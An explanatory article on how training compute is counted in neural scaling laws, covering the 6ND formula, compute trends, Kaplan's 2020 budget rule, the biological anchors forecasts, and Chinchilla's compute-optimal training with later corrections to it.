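# Compute in neural scaling laws: compute budgets and "compute-optimal" training

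## What training compute is, and how it was measured before 2020

Neural scaling laws are formulas, fitted to experiments, that relate a neural network's prediction error to its size, the amount of its training data and the amount of arithmetic used to train it, called "compute". Researchers have fitted them to image classifiers and speech recognizers, but the best known describe language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers often start with a compute budget, the total compute for one training run, and then decide how large a model to build and how much text to train it on. A model is "compute-optimal" if its size and amount of training data give the lowest error possible within that budget.

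### The quantities in a scaling law

A language model takes text and calculates a probability for every possible next piece of text. The adjustable numbers in that calculation are the model's parameters, and their count, N, is the model's size. Most of them are weights on the connections between one layer of artificial neurons and the next, so connecting 1,000 neurons to 1,000 others takes a million weights. GPT-3, which OpenAI published in 2020, has 175 billion parameters.

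The pieces of text, called tokens, are short words, fragments of longer words, and punctuation marks. D is the number of tokens in training. English text has somewhat more tokens than words. The web text used in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) contained 16.2 billion words and 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 tokens per word.

Pretraining is the long first phase of training, in which the model learns to predict the next token. Pretraining loss is the model's average error at this task, so lower is better. The error at each position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. The error is 0.69 for a probability of one half and 2.30 for a probability of one tenth, so a text with just those two positions would have a loss of 1.50. A model that spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary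 of 50,000 tokens would have a loss of about 10.8.

Most scaling laws are power laws of the form f(x) = ax^(−k). Multiplying x by a fixed factor always multiplies f by another fixed factor. If k = 0.5, for example, the error halves each time the data quadruples. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) surveyed 51 scaling papers in *(Mis)Fitting* and found that 45 fitted a power law. Power laws are attractive largely because they are straight lines on a graph with logarithmic axes, so researchers can train small models, draw the line and extend it to predict the performance of a large one.

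### Counting the arithmetic

*Compute and Energy Consumption Trends in Deep Learning Inference* (2021) notes that people use "compute" to mean both a number of operations and a number of operations per second. In scaling laws, it means the number of operations. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, meaning a single addition or multiplication. FLOP per second measures a chip's speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calculates that an Nvidia A100 chip running at 312 trillion FLOP per second performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week.

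The abbreviations are easy to confuse because "FLOPs" means a number of floating-point operations, while "FLOPS" means operations per second. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes regulatory compute thresholds as measured in operations per second, although the figures it lists, from 10^24 to 10^26, are totals for a whole training run. Papers also differ in how they count a multiply-add, which is a multiplication followed immediately by an addition. Some count it as one operation, but scaling work conventionally counts it as two, so a reader who misses the difference is off by a factor of two.

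For a standard language model a short formula gives the count:

C ≈ 6ND

Training compute can be estimated by adding up the arithmetic that each weight requires for each token. In the forward pass, where the model produces its prediction, every weight multiplies one incoming number, and the product is added to a running sum. This multiplication and addition make 2 FLOP per parameter, or 2N FLOP per token for a model with N parameters.

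The backward pass then works from the output back through the layers to find how the loss changes with each weight. It computes two gradients (rates of change of the loss) at each layer. The training program uses the gradient with respect to the layer's weights to adjust them, and the gradient with respect to the layer's inputs is the starting point for the preceding layer's calculation. If the layer computes y = Wx, and g is the gradient at y, these are the matrix products gxᵀ and Wᵀg. Each takes about as much arithmetic as the forward pass, 2 FLOP per parameter. The backward pass therefore takes 4N FLOP per token, twice as many as the forward pass, which is also the ratio in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022). Together the passes take 6N FLOP per token, or 6ND over D tokens. Text that the model goes through twice counts twice in D.

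GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, so its compute was

6 × 175 billion × 300 billion = 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, lists the model's training compute as 3.14 × 10^23 floating-point operations, calculated from 174.6 billion parameters rather than the rounded 175 billion.

Numbers of this size are awkward, so older papers often use a bigger unit, the petaflop/s-day. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) defines it as 10^15 operations per second for one day, or 10^15 × 86,400 = 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. Despite the "per second" in its name, the unit measures a total number of operations, and OpenAI compares it to the kilowatt-hour, which measures an amount of energy. Training GPT-3 took about 3,650 petaflop/s-days.

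### What 6ND leaves out

N in the formula must be the number of parameters used to process each token. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which send each token through only a small part of the network. *ÜberWeb* (2026) still uses 6ND for these models, but counts only the active parameters. Trinity Large, one of the models in its comparison, has 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active for any one token. With 17 trillion training tokens, its compute is 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using all 400 billion parameters would give a figure about thirty times too high.

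The formula also omits some of the arithmetic in attention, the operation by which a model relates each token to the ones before it. This arithmetic multiplies tokens' internal representations with one another and uses no parameters, so a count per parameter misses it. Kaplan and colleagues estimate that the ratio of the omitted arithmetic to the rest is the context length divided by twelve times the model's width (the count of numbers that represent one token inside the model). For GPT-3, which has a context of 2,048 tokens and a width of 12,288, the ratio is only 1.4 percent. At the same width, the omitted arithmetic would be 87 percent of the rest for a context of 128,000 tokens and nearly seven times the rest for a million tokens. Li and colleagues therefore warn that 6ND may not hold for models with contexts in that range, though the error affects only the part of training that uses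 such long texts.

The compute used before the final run is probably a larger gap. Researchers commonly count the operations needed to train the final version of a system, according to *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* by Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models and their compute. This count leaves out test models, abandoned designs and runs that failed halfway. How much these add varies, but the difference can be large. In one early case, Google's Neural Architecture Search project, a program tried out 12,800 candidate networks. OpenAI counted all of them and arrived at 22 petaflop/s-days, whereas a single candidate would have come to less than 0.002 petaflop/s-days.

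A second way to estimate compute requires no knowledge of the model. It multiplies the number of chips by the running time, the chips' peak speed, and their utilization, which is the share of peak speed they reach in practice. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another, and Epoch AI's *Estimation* puts typical utilization in large training runs at 30 to 50 percent. Where both methods are possible, they tend to agree. For AlexNet, the image classifier that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, OpenAI got 0.0054 petaflop/s-days by counting operations and 0.0058 from two graphics chips running for five and a half days. The estimates for Neural Architecture Search were further apart, at 22 and 31 petaflop/s-days. OpenAI aimed only for accuracy within a factor of two or three, which is good enough for a quantity that grows a hundred-thousandfold.

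### Scaling research before 2020

The idea that error falls as a power law is older than large language models. Michele Banko and Eric Brill found a similar pattern in 2001, when they trained programs to choose between easily confused words on up to a billion words of text. Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu's research laboratory ran the first broad test in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017). They divided the training sets for four tasks into subsets, each roughly twice the size of the one before. For each subset, they searched for the model size that gave the lowest error on held-out data, then plotted that error against the amount of data. The work used about 50 years of processor time.

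The points followed power laws in all four tasks, but the slopes were much shallower than the exponents of 0.5 or 1 that most theoretical work predicted. The right-hand column below uses the exponents to show the increase in data that would halve the error if the trend continued.

| Task | Exponent | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Lower theoretical prediction | 0.5 | 4 times |
| Image classification (top-1 error) | 0.309 | 9 times |
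| Speech recognition | 0.299 | 10 times |
| Machine translation | 0.128 | 225 times |
| Word-level language modeling | 0.0656 | 39,000 times |

The last figure is an extrapolation far outside the experiment, in which the largest text sample was 400 times the size of the smallest. It still shows why language modeling came to need so much data and so many machines. Each doubling of the text reliably lowered the loss, but only by about 4 percent. Two quite different network architectures gave language-model curves with nearly identical slopes, and across the tasks, improved designs lowered the curve without making it steeper.

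Hestness and colleagues also measured how the best model size changed with the amount of data. For word-level language models, it grew roughly as the 0.69 power of the amount of text, so doubling the text called for about 1.6 times the parameters. The Baidu study started from the amount of data and derived compute from it, and the paper suggests using the curves to work out how much computing a target accuracy would require. *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) predicted error from model size and data together.

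In May 2018, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez published *AI and compute* for OpenAI, which charted the estimated training compute of well-known systems from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go-playing program. They found a 300,000-fold increase. The best-fitting trend was a doubling every 3.4 months, or roughly a factor of ten a year. If compute had doubled every two years, the historical pace of improvement in chips known as Moore's law, it would have increased sevenfold over the same period.

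That rate did not hold up. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) point out in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* that it was based on 15 systems. With 123 systems, they found a doubling time of about six months since 2010 and about 20 months before that. Much of the difference seems to arise because the OpenAI chart ended with AlphaGo Zero and its sibling AlphaGo Master, which made the trend steeper. Both used extraordinary amounts of compute for their time, mostly to generate training data by simulating games. Epoch AI found in 2024 that these two programs alone distort the trend, making growth look faster before their release and slower afterwards.

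Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, as updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 percent interval of 4 to 6 times. That is a doubling every 5.2 months. The samples differ, since the 2018 chart mixed vision, games and translation, but the gap between the two rates matters in a forecast. Five years at tenfold growth multiplies compute by 100,000, while five years at fivefold growth multiplies it by about 3,100. In Epoch AI's list of models, compute rises from 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP for GPT-3 in May 2020 to 5.0 × 10^26 for xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025, a factor of 1,600. Most of the growth comes from higher spending, as training costs have been rising 3.5-fold a year, while the performance that a dollar buys in AI chips has risen by about half each year.

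### Why compute suits planning

Amodei and Hernandez chose to chart compute partly because it was easy to measure. Better algorithms and better data also drive progress, they wrote, but both are hard to track, whereas compute is "unusually quantifiable". For a laboratory about to train a model there is a more practical reason. It knows how many chips it has and how long it can spare them before it knows what it will build, and those two facts, with a guess at utilization, fix the budget. (That compute can be estimated before training is also among the reasons that Heim and Koessler give for using it in legal thresholds.)

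The title of one paper puts the decisions in exactly this order: *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* (2022). GPUs are the graphics chips on which most training runs. Suppose they are A100s at 40 percent utilization. A million hours then yields

10^6 hours × 3,600 seconds × 312 × 10^12 FLOP per second × 0.4 ≈ 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP,

somewhat more than GPT-3 took. Since C ≈ 6ND, the product of parameters and tokens must be about 7.5 × 10^22, and the budget leaves everything else open. The laboratory could train a model of 175 billion parameters on 430 billion tokens, which is 2.5 tokens per parameter. It could train 50 billion parameters on 1.5 trillion tokens, at 30 per parameter, or 10 billion on 7.5 trillion, at 750. The arithmetic is the same in each case, but the loss is not, and only experiments can show which division of the budget makes it lowest.

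## 2020 and 2021: The first rule for dividing a compute budget

In January 2020, Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, published experiments on how to divide a compute budget. They concluded that a developer with a bigger budget should put most of the increase into a bigger model and only a little into more text. The proportions turned out to be wrong, but the rule guided the design of large models for about two years. Researchers continued to start from a fixed budget after they dropped the rule.

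### The experiments

The researchers trained transformers, the type of network behind nearly all of today's language models, on web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The models ranged from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, and the training sets from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. These parameter counts exclude embeddings, the tables that hold a list of numbers for each token in the vocabulary and each position in the text. When the researchers included embeddings, the loss seemed to depend on the number of layers as well as on size, but without them, models of almost any depth followed the same trend. The network's proportions also hardly mattered. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3 percent of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. The researchers could therefore use N alone to represent a model's design.

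Most runs adjusted the model's weights 250,000 times, reading a batch of 524,288 tokens before each adjustment, for a total of about 131 billion tokens. The learning rate, which sets how far each adjustment moves the weights, rose over the first 3,000 adjustments and then fell gradually to zero. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) later attributed part of the rule's error to using this same learning-rate schedule across runs.

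Kaplan and colleagues fitted a power law for each of the three factors that can limit a model's performance. Each law assumes that the other two factors are not limiting performance.

| What limits the model | Exponent | Fall in loss from a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 0.076 | 16% |
| Training tokens (D) | 0.095 | 20% |
| Compute (C), divided in the best way | 0.050 | 11% |

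At the rate in the last row, halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute. The trends held over eight orders of magnitude of compute with no sign of flattening, though they must flatten eventually because no model can predict text perfectly.

### Finding the best model for a fixed budget

To compare ways of dividing a budget, the researchers needed to know the loss of a model of any size after any amount of training. They fitted this formula to their training curves:

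L(N, S) = (6.5 × 10^13 / N)^0.077 + (2,100 / S)^0.76

S is the number of training steps, corrected for batch size. The size term, which contains N, is the loss that would remain however long the model trained. The training term, which contains S, is the extra loss from stopping after S steps.

With a fixed compute budget C, the number of training steps is about C/(6NB), because C ≈ 6ND and D is the number of steps times the batch size B. Doubling the model's size therefore halves the number of steps. As N increases, the size term falls and the training term rises, so the loss falls to a minimum and then rises. The best model size for the budget is at that minimum.

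At a fixed budget C, raising N by 1 percent lowers the size term by 0.077 percent and raises the training term by 0.76 percent. The loss is lowest when these two changes cancel, which happens when the training term is 0.077/0.76, or about one tenth, of the size term. This ratio is the same for every budget, but the N that produces it grows with C. In the experiments, the best N grew as C^0.73, close to the formula's prediction of C^0.71, so the number of tokens grew as C^0.27.

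The paper's fitted constants give one starting point of 1.3 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, which costs about 1.6 × 10^20 FLOP. From there the rule gives:

| Budget | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Loss relative to start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 1.3 billion | 20 billion | 15 | 1 |
| 10× | 7.0 billion | 37 billion | 5.3 | 0.89 |
| 100× | 37 billion | 69 billion | 1.8 | 0.79 |

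With 100 times the compute, the model becomes 29 times larger, while the training text grows only 3.5-fold. Nearly all the extra text goes into larger batches, which many chips can process in parallel, so the number of training steps grows only as C^0.03, or about 15 percent for 100 times the compute.

Hestness and colleagues had reported the opposite in 2017, that the amount of text grows faster than the best model size. Kaplan and colleagues noted the disagreement but did not resolve it.

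### Why the rule meant stopping early

Researchers usually trained a model until it was close to convergence, the point where further training barely lowers the loss. Kaplan and colleagues assumed that training typically stopped when the loss was 2 percent above its final value. They calculated that stopping at 10 percent above it was the most efficient use of compute, because the training term in their formula is then a tenth of the size term. By that formula, a model with 1.3 billion parameters could approach a loss of 2.30 with unlimited training, but it is most efficient to stop at about 2.53.

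The reason is that training a model to within 2 percent of its final loss takes roughly eight times as many steps as training it to within 10 percent. A larger model reaches the same loss in far fewer steps and with less text. "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" calculates that reaching a given loss by stopping at 10 percent instead of 2 percent requires a model 2.7 times larger, but takes 7.7 times fewer weight adjustments and 65 percent less compute. The paper concludes that "big models may be more important than big data."

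### The authors' reservations

A developer can depart a long way from the optimal model size without using much more compute. A model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the optimal size reaches the same loss with at most 20 percent more. Kaplan and colleagues noted that a smaller model is cheaper to run after training, while a model 2.2 times the optimal size needs 45 percent fewer training steps, which saves time if enough chips are available.

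They also wrote that they had no solid theory for any of the laws, and so no good way to tell where the laws would fail. And they had not tried higher learning rates for the short runs that their rule recommended.

The laws contradict each other at large enough compute budgets. Under the rule, training data grows as C^0.27. By the law for data, loss falls as D^−0.095 when data is the limit, so it can fall no faster than about C^−0.03. But the law for compute predicts that loss falls as C^−0.05, which eventually gives a lower loss than that amount of data allows. The two predictions meet near 10^4 petaflop/s-days (8.6 × 10^23 FLOP), at about a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, though the authors thought this could be off by a factor of ten either way. They concluded that the laws could not hold beyond that point, and conjectured that a model there might have extracted all the reliable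 information in text.

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" described the crossing as many orders of magnitude away. It was that far beyond the paper's own experiments, but GPT-3, which OpenAI published four months later, used about 3,650 petaflop/s-days. Developers were already applying the rule within a factor of three of the compute budget at which the paper predicted it would break down.

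### The 300-billion-token habit

Over the next two years, the largest models grew while their training data did not. The sizes and token counts below come from Hoffmann and colleagues.

| Model | Developer | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | Google | 137 billion | 168 billion | 1.2 |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Jurassic-1 | AI21 Labs | 178 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
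| Gopher | DeepMind | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| MT-NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |

They attribute the pattern to Kaplan's rule and to imitation of GPT-3's training setup. The two may have worked together. For GPT-3's compute budget, Kaplan's constants give roughly 310 billion parameters and 150 billion tokens, so GPT-3 was smaller than the rule advised and trained on about twice as much text. Developers who copied its 300 billion tokens would not have needed more under the rule until their budget reached about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, eleven times GPT-3's. Below that, they could follow the rule and use extra compute to add parameters without enlarging the dataset.

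### Biological anchors: from compute to dates

If performance depended so regularly on compute, a forecaster could try to predict AI progress by predicting compute. Ajeya Cotra, who had commented on drafts of the Kaplan paper, did this for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research. Her *Draft report on AI timelines*, released in September 2020 and usually known as "biological anchors", forecasts when AI will become transformative, meaning that it changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Cotra split the forecast into two questions: how much compute it would take to train such a system, and when someone would be able and willing to pay for it.

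No one knew the answer to the compute question, so Cotra used biological comparisons as anchors. One was the computation that a human brain performs while growing up, and another was the computation in all the animal brains of evolutionary history. For the anchors in between, she used estimates of brain computation to set the size of a neural network, then used scaling laws to work out how much data a model of that size would need. The data requirement also depended on the "horizon", roughly how long the system must act before anyone can tell whether it has done well, which Cotra varied from seconds to years. According to Epoch AI, she spread 90 percent of her probability over the anchors and kept 10 percent for the possibility that all of them were much too low.

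To estimate when a developer would pay for the training run, Cotra extended three trends: the price of compute, the improvement in training methods, and the most a developer would spend on one run. Suppose transformative AI needed 10^30 FLOP with the methods of 2020. Cotra assumed that a dollar then bought 10^17 FLOP, so the cost would be $10 trillion. She expected the price of compute to halve about every two and a half years, and better methods to halve the compute needed every two to three years. If both halve every two and a half years, the cost falls 256-fold in a decade, to $39 billion, and to about $150 million in two decades. The forecast date is the year when the falling cost meets the rising amount a developer would spend. Across all the anchors, the median was about 2050, with a 15 percent chance by 2036.

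The report became a standard reference among people who forecast AI. A reviewer on the forum LessWrong compared it to a climate model, in contrast to methods that just extend a temperature curve. The reviewer also pointed out that people who think data is the bottleneck can still use the framework by raising the compute requirement and choosing their own trend for data.

The main objection came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the risks of AI. He thought that the brain was no guide to how much compute a machine would need, and that progress in methods does not reduce the compute needed at a steady rate. In a dialogue quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022), he argued that if methods had become about fifty times more efficient since before deep learning, then the old methods with fifty times the compute should match anything deep learning could do in 2021. He plainly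 thought they could not. On this view, the decisive advances are new paradigms, and extending a trend line cannot predict when they will arrive.

Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy replied that he agreed with most of the specific criticisms but still found the method useful. He argued in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that it can be used to bound the date. This answers part of the objection, because a new paradigm would presumably bring the date forward, which is consistent with the claim that transformative AI is unlikely to take much longer than the forecast. A new paradigm would still undermine the median, which is the number most people remembered.

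The median was too late mainly because Cotra underestimated how fast training methods would improve, not for the reason Yudkowsky gave. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026) finds that no paradigm shift of the kind he expected had occurred, and that Cotra's forecasts of spending and the price of compute were close. She estimated that training methods would improve by about 30 percent a year, but the actual figure was about 200 percent. She had relied mainly on a study of image classifiers, in which the compute needed to match the 2012 program AlexNet halved every 16 months. She then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers could not optimize for it directly as they could for a narrow benchmark. She also wrote that she had spent less time on this estimate than on any other main part of the model.

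The consequences show up in effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency from better methods since a reference date. In a 2025 comparison reported by Astral Codex Ten, John Crox put the forecast growth at 3.6-fold a year and the actual growth at 10.7-fold. Over five years, these rates compound to about 600-fold and 140,000-fold. When Crox put the corrected rates into a later version of the model by Tom Davidson, the date for human-level AI moved to 2030. In 2022, the blogger Nostalgebraist had warned that such an elaborate model might really depend on one or two of its inputs, and had mentioned the forecast for improvements in methods almost in passing.

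Cotra had already moved her own median to about 2040 in August 2022. She now thought AI able to automate most AI research would be enough, since it could speed up the remaining work. She had also found that a dollar in 2020 bought nearly ten times as much compute as she had assumed.

Cotra bases her recent forecasts on measured AI capabilities. In January 2026, on her blog Planned Obsolescence, she gave a 10 percent chance that AI would do nearly all AI research by the end of the year. She also guessed that by then the best system would succeed half the time at programming tasks that take a human expert 24 hours. A model released in February reached an estimated 12 hours. In March, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called her programming forecasts much too conservative and raised her guess to over 100 hours. In November, the evaluation group METR, where she works,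 reported that capabilities at Anthropic had advanced about twice as fast over the past year as over the year before, and that AI automation was probably the main reason the faster pace was continuing. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, wrote that simple extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

Other forecasters have kept Cotra's unit but replaced her anchors. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) still estimate the effective compute needed for an AI that a company would value above its human programmers. They prefer to infer it from how much AI already speeds up software engineers, which no one could measure in 2020.

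## 2022: The Chinchilla model and "compute-optimal" training

In March 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind returned to Kaplan's question of how to divide a fixed compute budget between parameters and tokens. They trained more than 400 language models and concluded that parameters and tokens should grow at the same rate. If so, the largest models at the time were several times too big for their compute budgets and had been trained on far too little text. To test this, DeepMind trained Chinchilla.

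### Three estimates of the best division

Hoffmann and colleagues trained models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They used three methods to estimate the best division of compute between model size and training data.

One method used whole training curves. The researchers trained each model size four times, over training lengths that varied by a factor of 16, and plotted loss against compute. The lowest curve at any given compute budget shows the best model size for that budget. They found the best size at 1,500 budgets and fitted a power law to the results.

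In another method, the researchers fixed nine compute budgets in advance, from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 FLOP, and trained models of many sizes at each, giving every model just enough tokens to use up the budget. They plotted final loss against model size for each budget and called the result an IsoFLOP curve. The curve is U-shaped because a very small model cannot make good use of the text and a very large one gets too little of it. Its lowest point marks the best model size for that budget. This is the most direct of the three methods, since it requires no formula for the loss.

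The last method did use a formula, which the researchers fitted to the final losses of all the runs:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text. The size term, A/N^α, is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and the data term, B/D^β, is the extra loss from having only D tokens. As with Kaplan's formula, the best model size for a budget is where a small increase in N lowers the size term by as much as it raises the data term. This happens when α times the size term equals β times the data term. The best N grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and the best D as C^(α/(α+β)). If α and β are equal, both exponents are 0.5.

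| Method | Exponent for parameters | Exponent for tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Envelope of training curves | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| IsoFLOP curves | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Fitted formula | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.73 | 0.27 |

With exponents of 0.5, a model trained with ten times the compute should have 3.2 times the parameters and train on 3.2 times the tokens. IsoFLOP experiments on two other datasets gave parameter exponents of 0.50 for web pages and 0.53 for computer code.

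### Twenty tokens per parameter

If parameters and tokens grow at the same rate, the ratio between them stays constant. By the training-curve method, a model with 1 billion parameters should train on 20.2 billion tokens, one with 10 billion on 205 billion, and one with a trillion on 21.2 trillion. The rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter comes from these pairs.

The rule makes planning very simple. Putting D = 20N into C ≈ 6ND gives C ≈ 120N², so

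N ≈ √(C/120).

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which took 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP. The compute-optimal choice for that budget would have been about 51 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens. For a laboratory with a million hours on A100 chips, or about 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP, it would be 61 billion parameters and 1.2 trillion tokens.

### Chinchilla against Gopher

DeepMind had already used an estimated 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP to train Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. For the same compute budget, the three methods gave an optimal size of between 40 and 70 billion parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues chose the top of that range, partly because of the limits of their dataset, and trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens.

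| Test | Chinchilla | Gopher |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 67.6% | 60.0% |
| BIG-bench (62 varied tasks) | 65.1% | 54.4% |
| RACE-h (reading comprehension) | 82.3% | 71.6% |
| Natural Questions (factual questions, 64 examples given) | 35.5% | 28.2% |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 77.4% | 74.5% |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 80.8% | 79.2% |

Chinchilla did better than Gopher on 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects and worse on four, including college mathematics and formal logic. Its overall MMLU score was higher than the 63.4 percent that a group of competitive forecasters had predicted for June 2023. Chinchilla also beat the 530-billion-parameter MT-NLG on three of four common-sense tests, although MT-NLG had used about 50 percent more compute.

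The comparison was not perfectly controlled. Chinchilla had a slightly different tokenizer and a better optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the weights), and it used about 17 percent more compute than Gopher by the 6ND estimate. Its training text was also more than four times as long, and so more likely to include some of the test passages. A smaller experiment better isolates the effect of dividing the budget differently between model size and training text. The researchers used 10^21 FLOP to train each of two models, one with 2.8 billion parameters, close to the optimal size by their own method, and one with 4.7 billion, close to the optimal size by Kaplan's. The smaller model finished with the lower loss.

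### The phrase "compute-optimal"

Kaplan and colleagues used the term "compute-efficient" training. Hoffmann and colleagues put "compute-optimal" in their title, and it became the standard term. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) also credits Hoffmann and colleagues with introducing the concept, which seems too generous because Kaplan and colleagues had already looked for the model size that gives the lowest loss at a fixed budget. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) attributes the definition to both papers.

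They also point out that the definition is narrow. The lowest pretraining loss does not guarantee the best performance on any particular task. The definition also leaves out the compute needed to run the model after training.

### From bigger models to a shortage of text

Under the new rule, large models would need far more text. A compute-optimal model with 10 trillion parameters would need to be trained on 216 trillion tokens. Even Chinchilla's training run went through its Wikipedia text 3.4 times.

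In July 2022 the blogger Nostalgebraist drew attention to the problem in a LessWrong post, "chinchilla's wild implications", which argued that data, and no longer model size, was what held language models back. The published formula supports this strikingly. Its constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, which give:

| Model | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
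| Gopher | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.993 |
| Chinchilla | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.937 |

Making Gopher infinitely large would remove only the size term, leaving a loss of 1.941, slightly worse than Chinchilla's. On these numbers, no model trained on 300 billion tokens could have matched Chinchilla. The post helped shift discussion from how large models could become to how much usable text existed.

### Why the two papers disagreed

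Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference between their results and Kaplan's to Kaplan's use of the same learning-rate schedule for every run. Kaplan's group used losses from partway through long runs as estimates for shorter runs, but a run scheduled to end at that point would have reached a lower loss. The Kaplan experiments therefore made training on small amounts of text look worse than it was. Hoffmann and colleagues showed that a badly matched schedule raises the loss, but not that it changes the exponent.

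Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, found a simpler explanation, that Kaplan had left embeddings out of the parameter count. Embeddings make up most of a very small model's parameters. Their number grows in proportion to the model's width, while the number of other parameters grows roughly as the cube of the width, because larger models usually have more layers as well as wider ones.

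Suppose the 20-to-1 rule is correct and a developer doubles the width of a tiny model made almost entirely of embeddings. The total parameter count doubles, so the number of tokens should double too. But the parameters in Kaplan's count increase eightfold, and compute calculated from that count increases 8 × 2 = 16-fold. The exponent then appears to be log 8 / log 16 = 0.75, even though the true exponent is 0.5.

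Real models lie between this extreme and the opposite one, where embeddings are negligible. Pearce and Song therefore simulated Kaplan's study, using Hoffmann's loss formula and 20 model sizes across Kaplan's range. They obtained exponents of 0.74 to 0.78, depending on the constants in the formula. They also trained five models with at most 4.6 million parameters each. Counting all parameters gave an exponent of 0.49, and leaving out embeddings gave 0.74.

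Porian and colleagues ran a much larger test, with over 900 training runs and models of up to 901 million parameters. They imitated Kaplan's setup and then changed it step by step. The exponents below are for RefinedWeb, a dataset of web pages.

| Change to the setup | Exponent for parameters |
|---|---|
| Imitation of Kaplan's setup | 0.84 |
| Count the compute used by the output layer | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warmup | 0.60 |
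| Match the learning-rate schedule to each run | 0.57 |
| Tune the optimizer for each model size, with a constant learning rate | 0.50 |

(The imitation starts above 0.73 because Kaplan's raw exponent was 0.88, before a correction for batch size.)

The output layer turns the model's internal numbers into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Omitting it understated compute by roughly 10 percent in the larger models and 90 percent in the smallest. Kaplan's warmup, the opening stretch when the learning rate rises, lasted longer than some small models should have trained in total. Those models needed extra text to get past the warmup, so the estimated best token count was too high at small compute budgets and grew too slowly as compute increased. Kaplan's large batches also distorted the results, because they left small models with only a few hundred weight updates.

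Both studies are evidence against Hoffmann's explanation. Matching the schedule to each run lowered Porian's exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57, and the last change brought it to 0.50 without any learning-rate decay. In Pearce and Song's experiments, switching from Kaplan's type of schedule to Hoffmann's raised the exponent slightly, from 0.46 to 0.49, whereas Hoffmann's explanation implies a decrease. Porian and colleagues did find that matching the schedule substantially lowers the loss, especially in larger runs.

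The studies disagree somewhat about how much the parameter count explains, and Pearce and Song did not identify the warmup problem. But all the errors the studies found shrink as models grow. Kaplan's group measured the trend mostly in models small enough for these errors to matter, then extrapolated it to larger models where the errors hardly mattered.

### The mistake in Hoffmann's formula

Hoffmann's own paper also contained an inconsistency. For Gopher's budget, the training-curve method gave a best size of 67 billion parameters, while the fitted formula gave 40 billion. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, traced the difference to the fitting. They recovered 245 training runs from a figure in the paper's PDF, reading model size and compute from the position of each dot and the loss from its color. After setting aside five outliers, they fitted the same formula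 again:

L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The best model size for a budget C is N = G(C/6)^a, where a = β/(α+β) and G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)). For Gopher's 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP, the new constants give a = 0.5126 and G = 0.120, so

N = 0.120 × (9.6 × 10^22)^0.5126 ≈ 72 billion.

Dividing C/6 by N gives 1.3 trillion tokens. The same calculation with the original constants gives very different answers:

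| Constants | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| As printed in 2022 | 32 billion | 3.0 trillion | 93 |
| Original fit before rounding | 40 billion | 2.4 trillion | 59 |
| Refit by Besiroglu and colleagues | 72 billion | 1.3 trillion | 18 |

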